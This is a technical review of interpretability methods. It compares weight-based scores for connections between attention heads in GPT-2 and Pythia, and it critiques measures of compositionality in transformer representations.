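In GPT-2 small, single components did stand out. One component of inhibition head 8.6 had a composition score with mover head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's components, and the other inhibition heads showed a similar pattern. Two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out in their V-composition with the inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues call such narrow connections low-rank communication channels.

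They then tested whether the model uses these channels. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated name. This difference averaged about 0.7 in the intact model. Deleting the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head generally lowered it by 7% to 14%, a sizeable drop for one of 64 components in one of four heads, although the deletion had little effect in head 7.3. When they instead kept only the highest-scoring component in each inhibition head, the difference was still about 0.3.

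Another experiment replaced the output of inhibition head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that its highest-scoring component writes to. Negative multiples made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence and positive multiples made it avoid the second, regardless of which was the right answer. The channel therefore carries a name's position rather than the name itself. Other components and random heads did not have this effect.

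These changes also affected the model's answers. When Merullo and colleagues moved the signal in the inhibition channel between minimally different prompts, the correct name lost 97.5% of its advantage on average, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. With a direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose, the figures were 111.5% and 45.1%.

The same channels help the model keep track of longer lists. In one test, a prompt listed several objects, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing one. The researchers set three inhibition components to values chosen according to the position of the correct answer, which raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. This shows that the channel controls which object the model picks, but it is not a way to improve the model's performance on the task, because choosing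 the values requires knowing the answer.

The method failed for the central connection of the induction circuit, because no component stood out for K-composition between the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5. A likely reason is that an induction head has to tell thousands of tokens apart, which probably takes many directions, whereas one direction is enough to encode "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second name". If so, splitting a head into components would reveal connections that use few directions but make those that use many harder to see.

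Merullo and colleagues also tried to find circuits from the weights alone. Starting from one component of the inhibition head 7.9, they could pick out many of the heads it works with in the known circuit, but they knew from earlier experiments where to start. When they looked for new connections to the mover head 9.9, a component of head 8.3 had the highest composition score of any head. Head 8.3 attends to words that would fit the current context. After "reading", for example, it gave about 35% of its attention to a suitable noun such as "book" but only about 5% to an unsuitable one. Adding the component's direction to the residual stream raised the mover head's average attention to the word that head 8.3 had picked from 9% to only 12%, and the effect varied between examples.

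### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues keep the whole head but discard its singular values. Their projection kernel compares the subspace the earlier head can write to with the subspace the later head's queries, keys or values can read from.

The comparison uses principal angles. Take one direction from each space so that the angle between the two is as small as possible. This is the first principal angle. Then take another direction from each space, perpendicular to the one already chosen there, and again make the angle as small as possible. If both spaces have m dimensions, this gives m angles, and

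projection kernel = cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θₘ

The kernel ranges from 0, when the spaces are perpendicular, to m, when they are identical. For heads with 64-entry queries, keys and values, the maximum is 64. Two random spaces of that size in GPT-2 small have an expected kernel of 64²/768, or about 5.3.

The example with two directions per head, which illustrated the composition score, shows the difference:

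| Directions that coincide | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| The two strongest | 0.85 | 1 |
| The two weakest | 0.14 | 1 |
| Strongest with strongest, weakest with weakest | 0.86 | 2 |
| Each one's strongest with the other's weakest | 0.51 | 2 |

In the first two rows, the heads share one direction, so one principal angle is 0°, the other is 90°, and the kernel is 1. In the last two rows, the spaces are identical. Here the kernel equals the number of shared directions, while the composition score depends on which directions are shared.

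In an example like this, if the earlier head writes more strongly along a shared direction and the later head reads it correspondingly more weakly, the kernel stays the same, unlike the composition score. But the kernel can change even when the product of the two matrices doesn't. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and one head writes to the direction (1, 1) and another reads the same direction. The kernel is 1. If the first head halves what it writes to the first entry and the second head doubles its weight on that entry, the product is again unchanged, but the directions become (0.5, 1) and (2, 1), and the kernel falls to 0.64.

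Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations of 0.89 for queries, 0.84 for keys and 0.87 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% on at least one measure, the correlations are only −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Part of this drop comes from the selection, since a pair that scores low on one measure can enter the group only by scoring high on the other. Still, the two measures rank different pairs at the top, and those are the pairs a researcher would investigate first.

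### Using a known circuit as the test

To compare the rankings, Yamagiwa and colleagues marked 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as belonging to classes known from the name task. They ranked all the pairs of heads and checked how well the top of each ranking picked out the marked heads. Their measure, PR-AUC, is roughly the share of marked heads among the heads found so far, averaged over the course of finding all 36. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.25, since a quarter of the heads are marked.

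| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures of similarity between two matrices. The simplified composition score uses the same two matrices as the kernel, such as the earlier head's W_O and the later head's W_K, but keeps their singular values.

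On average, the composition score was barely better than a random ranking. It was useful only for keys, the kind of composition Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer model. The kernel did much better for queries and keys but not for values, where both general measures did better than it did. The kernel also had a higher average than the composition score in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

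This test is easier than finding connections, because a ranking gets credit for pairing two marked heads even if they aren't connected. It also loses credit for finding real connections that serve other purposes. Most text that GPT-2 small learned from has nothing to do with this task, so many of the other 108 heads presumably have such connections. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships outside this task, and they suggest repeating the test on other known circuits, such as the one for comparing years. The kernel also misses some connections within the name circuit, since even its top 30 pairs for keys don't include those from duplicate-token or induction heads to inhibition heads.

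The kernel did lead to a discovery outside the known circuit. Head 4.7 appeared in many of the top pairs, both as a reader and as a writer. Yamagiwa and colleagues then looked at its attention pattern and found that it attends mostly to the current position. Such a head can read what earlier heads wrote at a position and write it back in another form. But later heads could read the original signal directly from the residual stream, so the high scores don't show that those heads need head 4.7.

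### Should a score keep the singular values?

Wang argues for keeping the singular values because the composition score then gives no weight to key directions in the later head that no query matches, whereas the projection kernel gives them full weight.

Evidence from the inhibition heads, the earlier heads in this composition, supports the opposite conclusion. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the component with the largest singular value in each inhibition head, the mover head's preference for the correct name fell from about 0.7 to 0.04. When they kept the component with the highest composition score instead, it fell only to about 0.3. The directions these heads write to most strongly are therefore not the ones that matter for this task, yet they get the most weight in a whole-head score.

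A large singular value can mislead in this way if the head rarely receives anything along that direction. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix equals the average squared length of its output when the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that vectors in real transformers are not spread evenly. But the kernel doesn't use real inputs either. It replaces unequal weights with equal ones, which is also an assumption.

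The simplified composition score differs from the kernel only in keeping the singular values, so comparing the two helps isolate the effect of weighting by them. Dropping the singular values raised the result from 0.245 to 0.446 for queries and from 0.359 to 0.451 for keys, but lowered it slightly for values. The kernel's advantage therefore doesn't come only from using different matrices. The test covers one circuit, so it can't show that weighting all singular directions equally is better in general.

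The component scores are a compromise that fits both arguments. They keep the later head's singular values, so they ignore keys that no query matches, but they drop the earlier head's. A component with a tiny singular value can therefore score high even if the earlier head writes almost nothing through it. Choosing the best of 64 components also makes a high score by chance more likely. A researcher would still have to delete the component and see what changes.

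### A map of the whole model

Wang keeps the composition score but changes what counts as a high score. The resulting map covers every possible connection between heads, MLP neurons, embeddings and the unembedding in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

The first comparison is with random orientation. These are the shares of pairs in GPT-2 small that score more than two standard deviations above or below the chance level:

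| Kind of composition | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

On average, 47% of pairs of heads have composition scores above chance. Random orientation is too weak a baseline for identifying connections, because training gives heads shared directions whether or not one uses the other's output. For example, heads in every layer read the token embeddings more than chance would predict. The random distribution is also narrow, so even slight overlaps count as significant.

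Wang therefore compares each pair with other trained pairs, using what statisticians call an empirical null. The comparison group consists of all pairs with the same kind of composition and the same number of layers between them:

z = (score − median of the group) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance from the median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation if the scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose a group has a median of 0.05 and a median absolute deviation of 0.01. A score of 0.07 is far above the chance level of 0.036, but its z is only 1.3, which is unremarkable. A score of 0.10 has a z of 3.4. In GPT-2 small, a pair needed a z of roughly 3 to count as a connection.

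Using an ordinary standard deviation instead of the median would have removed 61% of the connections from the map, because strong connections inflate the standard deviation and so look less unusual.

This procedure selected 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads, or 3.7%. Wang set it to allow at most 5% false discoveries, meaning pairs that are no more closely aligned than usual. That figure depends on the assumption that most pairs in each group have no real connection and that their scores follow a normal distribution. The limit does not measure how many of the selected pairs exchange useful information.

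Many of the selected pairs are far apart. About 6% of pairs in adjacent layers have a connection, compared with 12.5% of pairs eleven layers apart. The choice of score may partly explain this, since Yamagiwa and colleagues noticed that the composition score often ranks distant pairs highly and the projection kernel does so less often.

For induction, the map agrees with the two-head account. For each of the five top-scoring induction heads, the earlier head with the highest K-composition score is the previous-token head 4.11 (L4H11). Wang describes this as finding the circuit blind. The scores used no information about behaviour, but recognising the induction circuit required knowing from attention patterns which heads were which. Whole-head scores can also find this connection even though Merullo and colleagues found no outstanding component in it. This is what one would expect if the connection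 uses many directions.

### How the connections change during training

In the public checkpoints of Pythia-160m, many pairs of heads score above chance early in training, and scores below chance become common later. By step 1,000, 61% of pairs are significantly above chance for keys and 73% for queries, and almost none are below. The share of pairs below chance for keys is 17% at step 4,000 and 27% at the end of training. For values, that share rises from 7% at step 1,000 to 63% at the end. In Pythia-2.8B, scores also rise above chance before many fall below it.

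A low score means two heads use directions closer to perpendicular than random ones would be. This could keep one head's output from interfering with what another reads, but Wang does not settle why low scores are so common for values.

Induction heads also appear in the Pythia models at around step 1,000. Most of the pairs whose composition scores rise above chance by then can't be part of an induction circuit, so the change is much broader than induction. This fits Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that the phase change may reflect a general ability to combine layers.

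### Removing a group of heads found on the map

The map shows which heads could pass information to each other, but not whether they do. To test whether it identifies important heads, Wang used an algorithm that divides a network into communities, groups whose members have more connections to each other than expected. The algorithm found five communities in GPT-2 small. One of them, with 30 heads, included the five top-scoring induction heads, head 4.11, and the mover heads 9.6 and 9.9.

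Wang replaced the outputs of these heads with their averages and measured the induction gain. The table also shows the effect of removing parts of the community:

| Heads removed | Number of heads | Gain lost | Gain lost with random heads from the same layers (median) | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five top-scoring induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
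| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Removing head 4.11 alone has almost no effect, even though it has the strongest connection to every one of the induction heads. The other 24 heads don't seem important either, since removing one of the five random sets used for comparison destroyed 36.1% of the gain. But removing all 25 heads destroys 72.9% of the gain, far more than the two separate effects combined. The simplest explanation is that some of the 24 heads can do the work of head 4.11 when it is missing. The connection that the weights suggest may therefore be real.

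The results for other models are harder to interpret:

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
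| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Removing the five top-scoring induction heads eliminates between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, and removing the whole community eliminates between 86.2% and 108.5%. A loss of more than 100% means the model predicts the second copy worse than the first.

The replication is clearest in GPT-2 Medium, where removing random heads has little effect. This model also shows how little the top induction scores can reveal about a model's dependence on particular heads. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads from the same layers is almost as harmful as removing the community, so the experiment provides little evidence about the map. The community in GPT-2 Large contains a quarter of the model's heads, and removing it raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains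 443 of 1,024 heads, so many layers have too few other heads for a proper comparison, and half of the "random" heads from the same layers belong to the community. The comparison with heads outside the community avoids that problem but no longer controls for depth.

Wang compared the communities with random heads and with their own parts, but not with groups of the same size chosen by another method. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 30 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores might destroy as much of the gain. So the experiment shows that the community contains most of what induction needs, but not that weights are better than attention for finding it.

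A test with MLP neurons is more directly related to the scores. Wang ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 destroyed less than 1% of the gain. Removing the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of all neurons, destroyed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. In Pythia-160m, removing the top 1,000 destroyed 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for random neurons, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats. The scores therefore identify neurons that matter as a group, although each one contributes very little.

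### Testing one route at a time

Removing a head cuts all its connections at once, but a K-composition score is meant to show only that the earlier head can change where the later head attends. To test this, a researcher has to separate the routes by which the earlier head affects the output.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, built software for this kind of test. They first run the intact model and save its attention patterns and values. Then they remove a head and run the model again, but insert some of the saved quantities into later layers. In a two-layer model without MLPs, removing a first-layer head then has these effects:

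| Saved quantities inserted into the second layer | Routes by which the removal can still affect the output |
|---|---|
| None | Queries, keys, values and the direct path to the logits |
| Attention patterns | Values and the direct path |
| Values | Queries, keys and the direct path |
| Attention patterns and values | The direct path only |

Suppose removing a head lowers accuracy by 20 points. If the drop is only 2 points when later heads' attention patterns are preserved but 19 when their values are preserved, the head matters mainly because it changes where later heads attend. A high V-composition score for that head would then describe a connection that contributes little to the task. If the drop is 2 points with the patterns preserved and 1 point with the values preserved, the head's effect through queries or keys can probably substitute for its effect through values, and vice versa,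 and neither test alone shows the head's importance.

Singh and colleagues trained a small model on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image from the same class as one of them. The model had to give the matching label, which requires the same match-and-copy operation as induction. When they preserved the patterns and values in the second layer and removed the first layer's outputs, accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Any contribution the first-layer heads made to the task therefore came almost entirely through the second layer.

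They found three previous-token heads in the first layer. Each could by itself bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance accuracy. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were many-to-many. They also found that V-composition played a noticeable part, whereas Olsson and colleagues had described induction mainly in terms of K-composition.

The induction heads were also redundant. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Singh and colleagues then kept only one second-layer head at a time. With only the strongest head left, accuracy was 98%, and several of the others also did well alone, which removing one head at a time had not shown. A head's accuracy in this test correlated well with how strongly it attended to the correct label.

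Interventions of this kind also avoid the problems that rotary embeddings and layer normalisation cause for weight-based scores. Singh and colleagues' model uses both. Merullo and colleagues consider rotary embeddings an obstacle to calculating Q- and K-composition scores, but Wang calculates these scores for the Pythia models from the unrotated matrices.

Merullo and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues as evidence that the composition score is very noisy in larger models. But the model Singh and colleagues studied has only two layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, for which the chance level is 0.125, compared with 0.036 for GPT-2 small. Results from such a narrow model can't show how noisy the score is in a large one.

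## Compositionality measures: predicting a whole from its parts

A compositionality measure compares a model's vector for a whole, such as "red circle", with a prediction of that vector made from the vectors for "red" and "circle". The composition score instead compares the weights of two heads.

Strong connections between heads and compositional phrase vectors can each occur without the other. The two heads of an induction circuit are strongly connected, but the circuit copies tokens and needn't represent any phrase as a combination of its words. A network without attention has no heads, but it can still produce phrase vectors that are close to sums of word vectors.

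The usual starting point is a definition that the logician Richard Montague gave in 1970 for the meanings of sentences. Write f(x) for the representation of a whole x with parts a and b. The representation is compositional if one composition function ∗ satisfies

f(x) = f(a) ∗ f(b)

for every whole. Addition is the simplest choice, but ∗ could also involve matrices or a neural network. The equation almost never holds exactly in a trained network, so the measures report how far it is from holding.

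### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this definition into a number called tree reconstruction error. The researcher first chooses a composition function and a distance between representations, and states how each input divides into parts. The parts can themselves have parts, hence the "tree". The calculation then has four steps:

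1. Give every basic part an unknown vector.
2. Combine these vectors with the composition function to predict the representation of each whole.
3. Adjust the vectors until the predictions are as close as possible to the actual representations.
4. Report the average distance that remains.

Suppose a model represents four objects by single numbers: 0 for a red circle, 1 for a red square, 1 for a blue circle and 2 for a blue square. If red and circle each have the value 0, and blue and square each have the value 1, then adding an object's color and shape values gives its number exactly, so the error is 0.

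In any additive fit, the predictions for the red circle and the blue square must have the same sum as the predictions for the red square and the blue circle. If the blue square changes to 4, the actual sums are 4 and 2, so the absolute errors on the four objects must total at least 2 and average at least 0.5. Setting red and circle to −0.25 each and blue and square to 1.75 each achieves this minimum. The predictions are −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and each is wrong by 0.5.

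The original values of 0 and 1 for the parts also give an average error of 0.5, but the whole error of 2 falls on the blue square. If the distance is the absolute difference, the two fits are equally good, so the average error is well defined but the error of a single object is not. This matters because Andreas also uses the errors of single items to rate individual phrases. Squaring the differences removes the ambiguity here, because the even split is then the only best fit.

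The result depends even more on the composition function. If the function adds two numbers and squares the sum, the values 0, 1, 1 and 4 now fit exactly, with 0 for red and circle and 1 for blue and square, while 0, 1, 1 and 2 no longer fit. So we can't call either set of values more compositional without first specifying which functions are allowed.

With no restriction on the composition function, the error disappears, because a function that lists the right answer for each pair of parts fits any four values. Andreas proves that such a function always exists if no two inputs have the same structure, and concludes that a researcher has to commit to a restricted function in advance. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) shows that the problem also occurs in practice. It used a small neural network as the composition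 function and got low errors even for randomly generated codes.

A representation that carries no information can also have a low error. If all four objects have the value 3, assigning 1.5 to every part makes addition fit exactly.

A stricter test is to predict wholes that were left out of the fit. From the values 0, 1 and 1, addition predicts 2 for the blue square, an error of 2 if the actual value is 4. Leaving out any of the other three objects also gives an error of 2, four times the error of the ordinary fit. The ordinary fit looks better because it has almost as many adjustable numbers as values to match. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, it would have 50 numbers for 625 objects, and the difference between the two errors would be much smaller. A list of right answers fails this test completely, because it has no entry for a missing combination.

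### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity, an older measure from research on the evolution of language, doesn't require a composition function. It is the rank correlation, across pairs of inputs, between the distance separating the inputs (for example, the number of attributes that differ) and the distance separating their representations.

The values 0, 1, 1 and 2 show how much topographic similarity can differ from tree reconstruction error. The four pairs of objects that differ in one attribute are all 1 apart. Of the two pairs that differ in both, the red circle and blue square are 2 apart, while the red square and blue circle are 0 apart because both have the value 1. The average distance is 1 in both groups, so the topographic similarity is 0, even though addition fits perfectly. If the model instead used perpendicular directions for colour and shape, addition would still fit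 perfectly, but the distances would be 1 and √2, and the topographic similarity would be 1.

Andreas proves that, under some conditions on the distance function, a low reconstruction error prevents similar inputs from having very different representations. Very different inputs can still have the same representation, because the result only puts an upper bound on the distance between representations.

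Korbak and colleagues compared seven measures on nine artificial codes for coloured shapes. Two codes had no structure, and one had a separate symbol for each colour and each shape. The other six were systematic in less obvious ways. In one, each colour and shape has a number, and the two symbols stand for the difference and the sum of those numbers, so changing only the colour changes both symbols. Topographic similarity rated only the simplest of the six as compositional, such as a code with a symbol for "not". Only tree reconstruction error with a linear composition function rated all six as compositional. Korbak and colleagues consider this important because natural language is full of such cases. For instance, a "good cook" is someone who cooks well, not someone who is good and also a cook.

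### Phrase vectors in transformers

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, applied the idea to the transformers BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They ran each model on a phrase and on its two halves separately, then tried to predict the model's vector for the phrase from its vectors for the halves. The vectors for the parts therefore came from the model rather than being fitted freely. The study used 823,000 phrases from a collection of English text with annotated grammar.

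The best predictor was usually an affine function, which multiplies each half's vector by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant vector. It generally beat plain addition and a small neural network. The second half of a phrase tended to get more weight than the first (20 versus 12 for BERT).

The researchers expected the predictions to be worse for idioms, whose meaning doesn't follow from their words. They collected human ratings of how compositional each phrase is. They paired idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, because people had rated frequent phrases as more compositional in older data sets. The correlation between the ratings and model scores was at most 0.19. Given an idiom and its ordinary partner, the best model gave the idiom the lower score in 60% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Andreas had found a stronger relationship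 in simple word vectors, with a correlation of −0.34 between reconstruction error and ratings of noun compounds. "Lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest errors, and "polo shirt" had one of the lowest.

Liu and Neubig take the weak correlation as a sign that the models may not distinguish idioms from other phrases properly. But they measure only the last layer, using phrases without surrounding text. A model could recognise an idiom from its context, or represent its meaning in an earlier layer, and still get the same scores.

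They built some of the phrase vectors by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a phrase, as many later studies do, and this also favours addition. A model that ignores context completely would give each word the same vector everywhere. If "red" is (2, 0) and "ball" is (0, 2), the average for "red ball" is (1, 1), exactly half the sum of its parts. The averaging alone would give this model a perfect score, even though the model hasn't combined anything. Averaging may also explain why longer phrases had higher scores with these vectors but not with vectors taken from a single token.

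### Why raw cosine similarity misleads

Most of these studies compare the predicted and actual vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. However, the vectors in many transformers cluster in a narrow cone, so even unrelated ones have high cosine similarity.

Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared component of length 3 and an individual component of length 1, with all components perpendicular to one another. Any two vectors then have a cosine of 0.90. The sum of two words' vectors has a cosine of 0.92 with the vector for their compound, even if the compound's individual component is unrelated to either word. This high cosine comes entirely from the shared component, so the sum would have the same cosine with any other compound and contains no information about this one.

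Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, provide a real example. They tried to predict the vectors of 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog", from the vectors of the two words in each. As a baseline they took the cosines between random pairs of compounds. They then measured how far the distribution of real scores was from the baseline distribution, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two are identical. Ridge regression, in the last two columns, is a linear prediction with many fitted weights:

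| Embedding model | Cosine, addition | Divergence, addition | Cosine, ridge regression | Divergence, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 | 0.932 | 0.501 |

BERT has the highest cosines and by far the lowest divergences. OpenAI's model has the lowest cosines, but its scores are about as far from the baseline as those of the other two recent models. Ranking the models by raw cosine would therefore have put BERT first, although it is the least compositional.

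None of the published divergence values exceeds 0.832, which is just below √ln 2 (about 0.833), the maximum of the square root of the divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms. A widely used software library returns this square root. If the researchers used this version, the three recent models are practically at the maximum, and the small differences between them mean nothing. The baseline is also lenient. In the invented example, random pairs had a cosine of 0.90 and the worthless prediction had 0.92, so even that prediction would slightly beat the baseline. Liu and Neubig used a better control, which compares each prediction with the vector of a randomly chosen phrase.

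Nagar and colleagues also made up 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough". Addition predicted their vectors about as well as those of existing compounds, with cosines of 0.862 and 0.854 in Mistral's model. They conclude that compositionality comes from the architecture and not from training. This doesn't follow, because a model can apply what it learned in training to a word it has never seen. Measuring a model before training would be a better test.

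### Layers and training with a permutation baseline

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, included an untrained model. They used 2,458 sentences from conversations with digital assistants, each labelled with the concepts it contains, such as location, theatre name and genre. These concepts occurred in 90 combinations. They left out one combination at a time, fitted one vector per concept to the other 89, and added the vectors for the left-out combination's concepts to predict its average sentence vector. They repeated this 100 times with the concept labels shuffled among the combinations, to measure how well the method does when the labels carry no information.

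The table gives some of their results for BERT during training and for the layers of SBERT, a model made for comparing sentences. The error ratio is an addition to their results, calculated from their cosines and loosely modeled on Liu and Neubig's control. It is 1 minus the real cosine, divided by 1 minus the shuffled cosine, so 0 means a perfect prediction and 1 means no better than shuffled labels. The last column shows how often the right combination was among the five closest to the prediction, which would happen about 6% of the time by guessing.

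| Model | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Error ratio | Right combination in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untrained | 0.9884 | 0.9882 | 0.98 | 44% |
| BERT, 20,000 steps | 0.8787 | 0.7722 | 0.53 | 55% |
| BERT, 100,000 steps | 0.9201 | 0.8323 | 0.48 | 55% |
| BERT, 2 million steps | 0.9538 | 0.9094 | 0.51 | 48% |
| SBERT, layer 0 | 0.8889 | 0.7808 | 0.51 | 59% |
| SBERT, layer 5 | 0.9409 | 0.8273 | 0.34 | 62% |
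| SBERT, layer 6 (last) | 0.7761 | 0.4865 | 0.44 | 59% |

The untrained BERT has the highest cosine in the table, but its cosine is just as high with shuffled labels. By this standard, training creates nearly all of the additive structure. The difference between the cosines with real and shuffled labels is largest at 20,000 steps, and the error ratio hardly changes after that. Guo and colleagues write that the structure keeps growing after 20,000 steps because the cosine rises and the distance between predicted and actual vectors falls, but the cosine with shuffled labels rises too.

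In the last column, however, the untrained model finds the right combination 44% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained one. This is probably because attention with random weights is almost uniform, so the sentence vector is roughly an average over the words, and sentences about the same concepts share many words. These vectors differ only slightly, but enough to rank the combinations. So Nagar and colleagues may be right that some additive structure comes from the architecture, although their experiment with new compounds doesn't show it.

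The results for SBERT's last layer depend on the choice of measure. The raw cosine falls sharply from layer 5 to layer 6, which Guo and colleagues describe as an abrupt drop in compositionality. But the difference between real and shuffled labels grows from 0.11 to 0.29, which would make the last layer the most compositional. The error ratio, which adjusts for how much room for improvement the baseline leaves, worsens moderately from 0.34 to 0.44. Compositionality therefore probably does drop, but much less than the raw cosine suggests.

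### Do compositional representations lead to better generalisation?

Much of the interest in these measures comes from the idea that compositional representations should help a model succeed on new combinations of familiar parts, which is called compositional generalisation. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) distinguishes compositional representation from compositional behaviour and notes earlier evidence that the representation doesn't necessarily lead to the behaviour.

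Andreas tested the link on 100 pairs of small neural networks. In each pair, a speaker network saw two objects with two attributes each and sent a string of symbols, from which a listener network had to recover the objects. Training left out a third of the possible combinations. Pairs whose messages had a lower reconstruction error lost less performance on the new combinations, with a correlation of 0.50. But they also tended to perform worse overall, with a correlation of 0.57 between error and reward, largely because many low-error languages were useless. In some, the speaker sent the same message whatever it saw, like the representation that gives every object the value 3.

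The networks also did not need a low error to generalise. Listeners for two languages with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same reward on new combinations, 0.61 and 0.59 respectively. Andreas therefore describes the relationship between error and generalisation as more nuanced than earlier work had suggested.

The homomorphism error is a recent measure related to tree reconstruction error. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) defines it for modifiers such as "twice". In each layer, a learned function for "twice" takes the vector for an expression and predicts the vector for the same expression modified by "twice". The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual vectors. The paper's title presents the measure as a predictor of generalisation. However, the vector for the modified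 expression is an average over the tokens of both the expression and the modifier, so part of what the function has to predict is already close to its input.

### The tree-projection score

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, took a different approach that needs neither a composition function nor a grammatical analysis. If a model builds up the meaning of a sentence from smaller phrases, its vector for "red apples" should depend only on those two words. To test this, they compared the usual vector for a phrase with one from a run in which, after a certain layer, the phrase's words could attend only to each other. The smaller the distance between the two vectors, the less the phrase depends on its context.

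A three-word sentence such as "red apples fell" has two possible trees, one that groups "red apples" first and one that groups "apples fell" first. Suppose the distance is 0.1 for "red apples" and 0.5 for "apples fell". The first tree then fits the model better. A randomly chosen tree would have an average distance of 0.3, so the tree-projection score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The single words and the whole sentence belong to both trees, so they cancel out. The subtraction keeps a model that ignores context completely from looking tree-like, because such a model has a distance of 0 for every phrase and therefore a score of 0.

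The score therefore measures whether a phrase has a stable vector, not whether that vector follows from the words by a simple rule. "Kick the bucket" would pass the test even with an arbitrary vector, as long as the model used that vector in every sentence. Murty and colleagues prove that the distances limit the error of the best tree-structured network that could imitate the model. But the proof allows that network to be as large as necessary, so it puts no real restriction on the composition function.

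They trained eight transformer encoders on three tasks. Two tasks involved translating sentences into logical formulas, and the third involved applying nested operations to lists. Seven of the eight encoders became more tree-like during training. For the two translation tasks, they also measured accuracy on new combinations at many points during five training runs. The tree-projection score predicted this accuracy better than accuracy on familiar kinds of examples did.

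On one task, the score and generalisation accuracy both rose during training, so some correlation was expected. But accuracy on familiar examples also improves with training, and it predicted generalisation less well than the score did, so the shared trend can't explain the whole result. The finding did not extend to the list task, where accuracy on familiar examples already predicted generalisation perfectly.

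It is also unclear whether the finding applies to language models. Murty and colleagues trained other encoders to fill in missing words instead, which is closer to how language models learn. Fewer of these encoders became more tree-like, and none developed trees that matched the grammar. The data sets were small, though, and a model trained on far more text might behave differently.

### Subspace matching and copying unfamiliar sequences

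Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, also link a score to generalisation, but "composition" in their title refers to the connection between heads. They take the ten directions that an earlier head's OV matrix writes to most strongly and the ten that a later head's QK matrix reads most strongly from the keys. Their subspace-matching score is the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the spaces spanned by these two sets. The score is 1 whenever the spaces share even one direction, so it doesn't show how much they overlap. Random directions in a model as wide as GPT-2 small would also score roughly 0.2 rather than 0.

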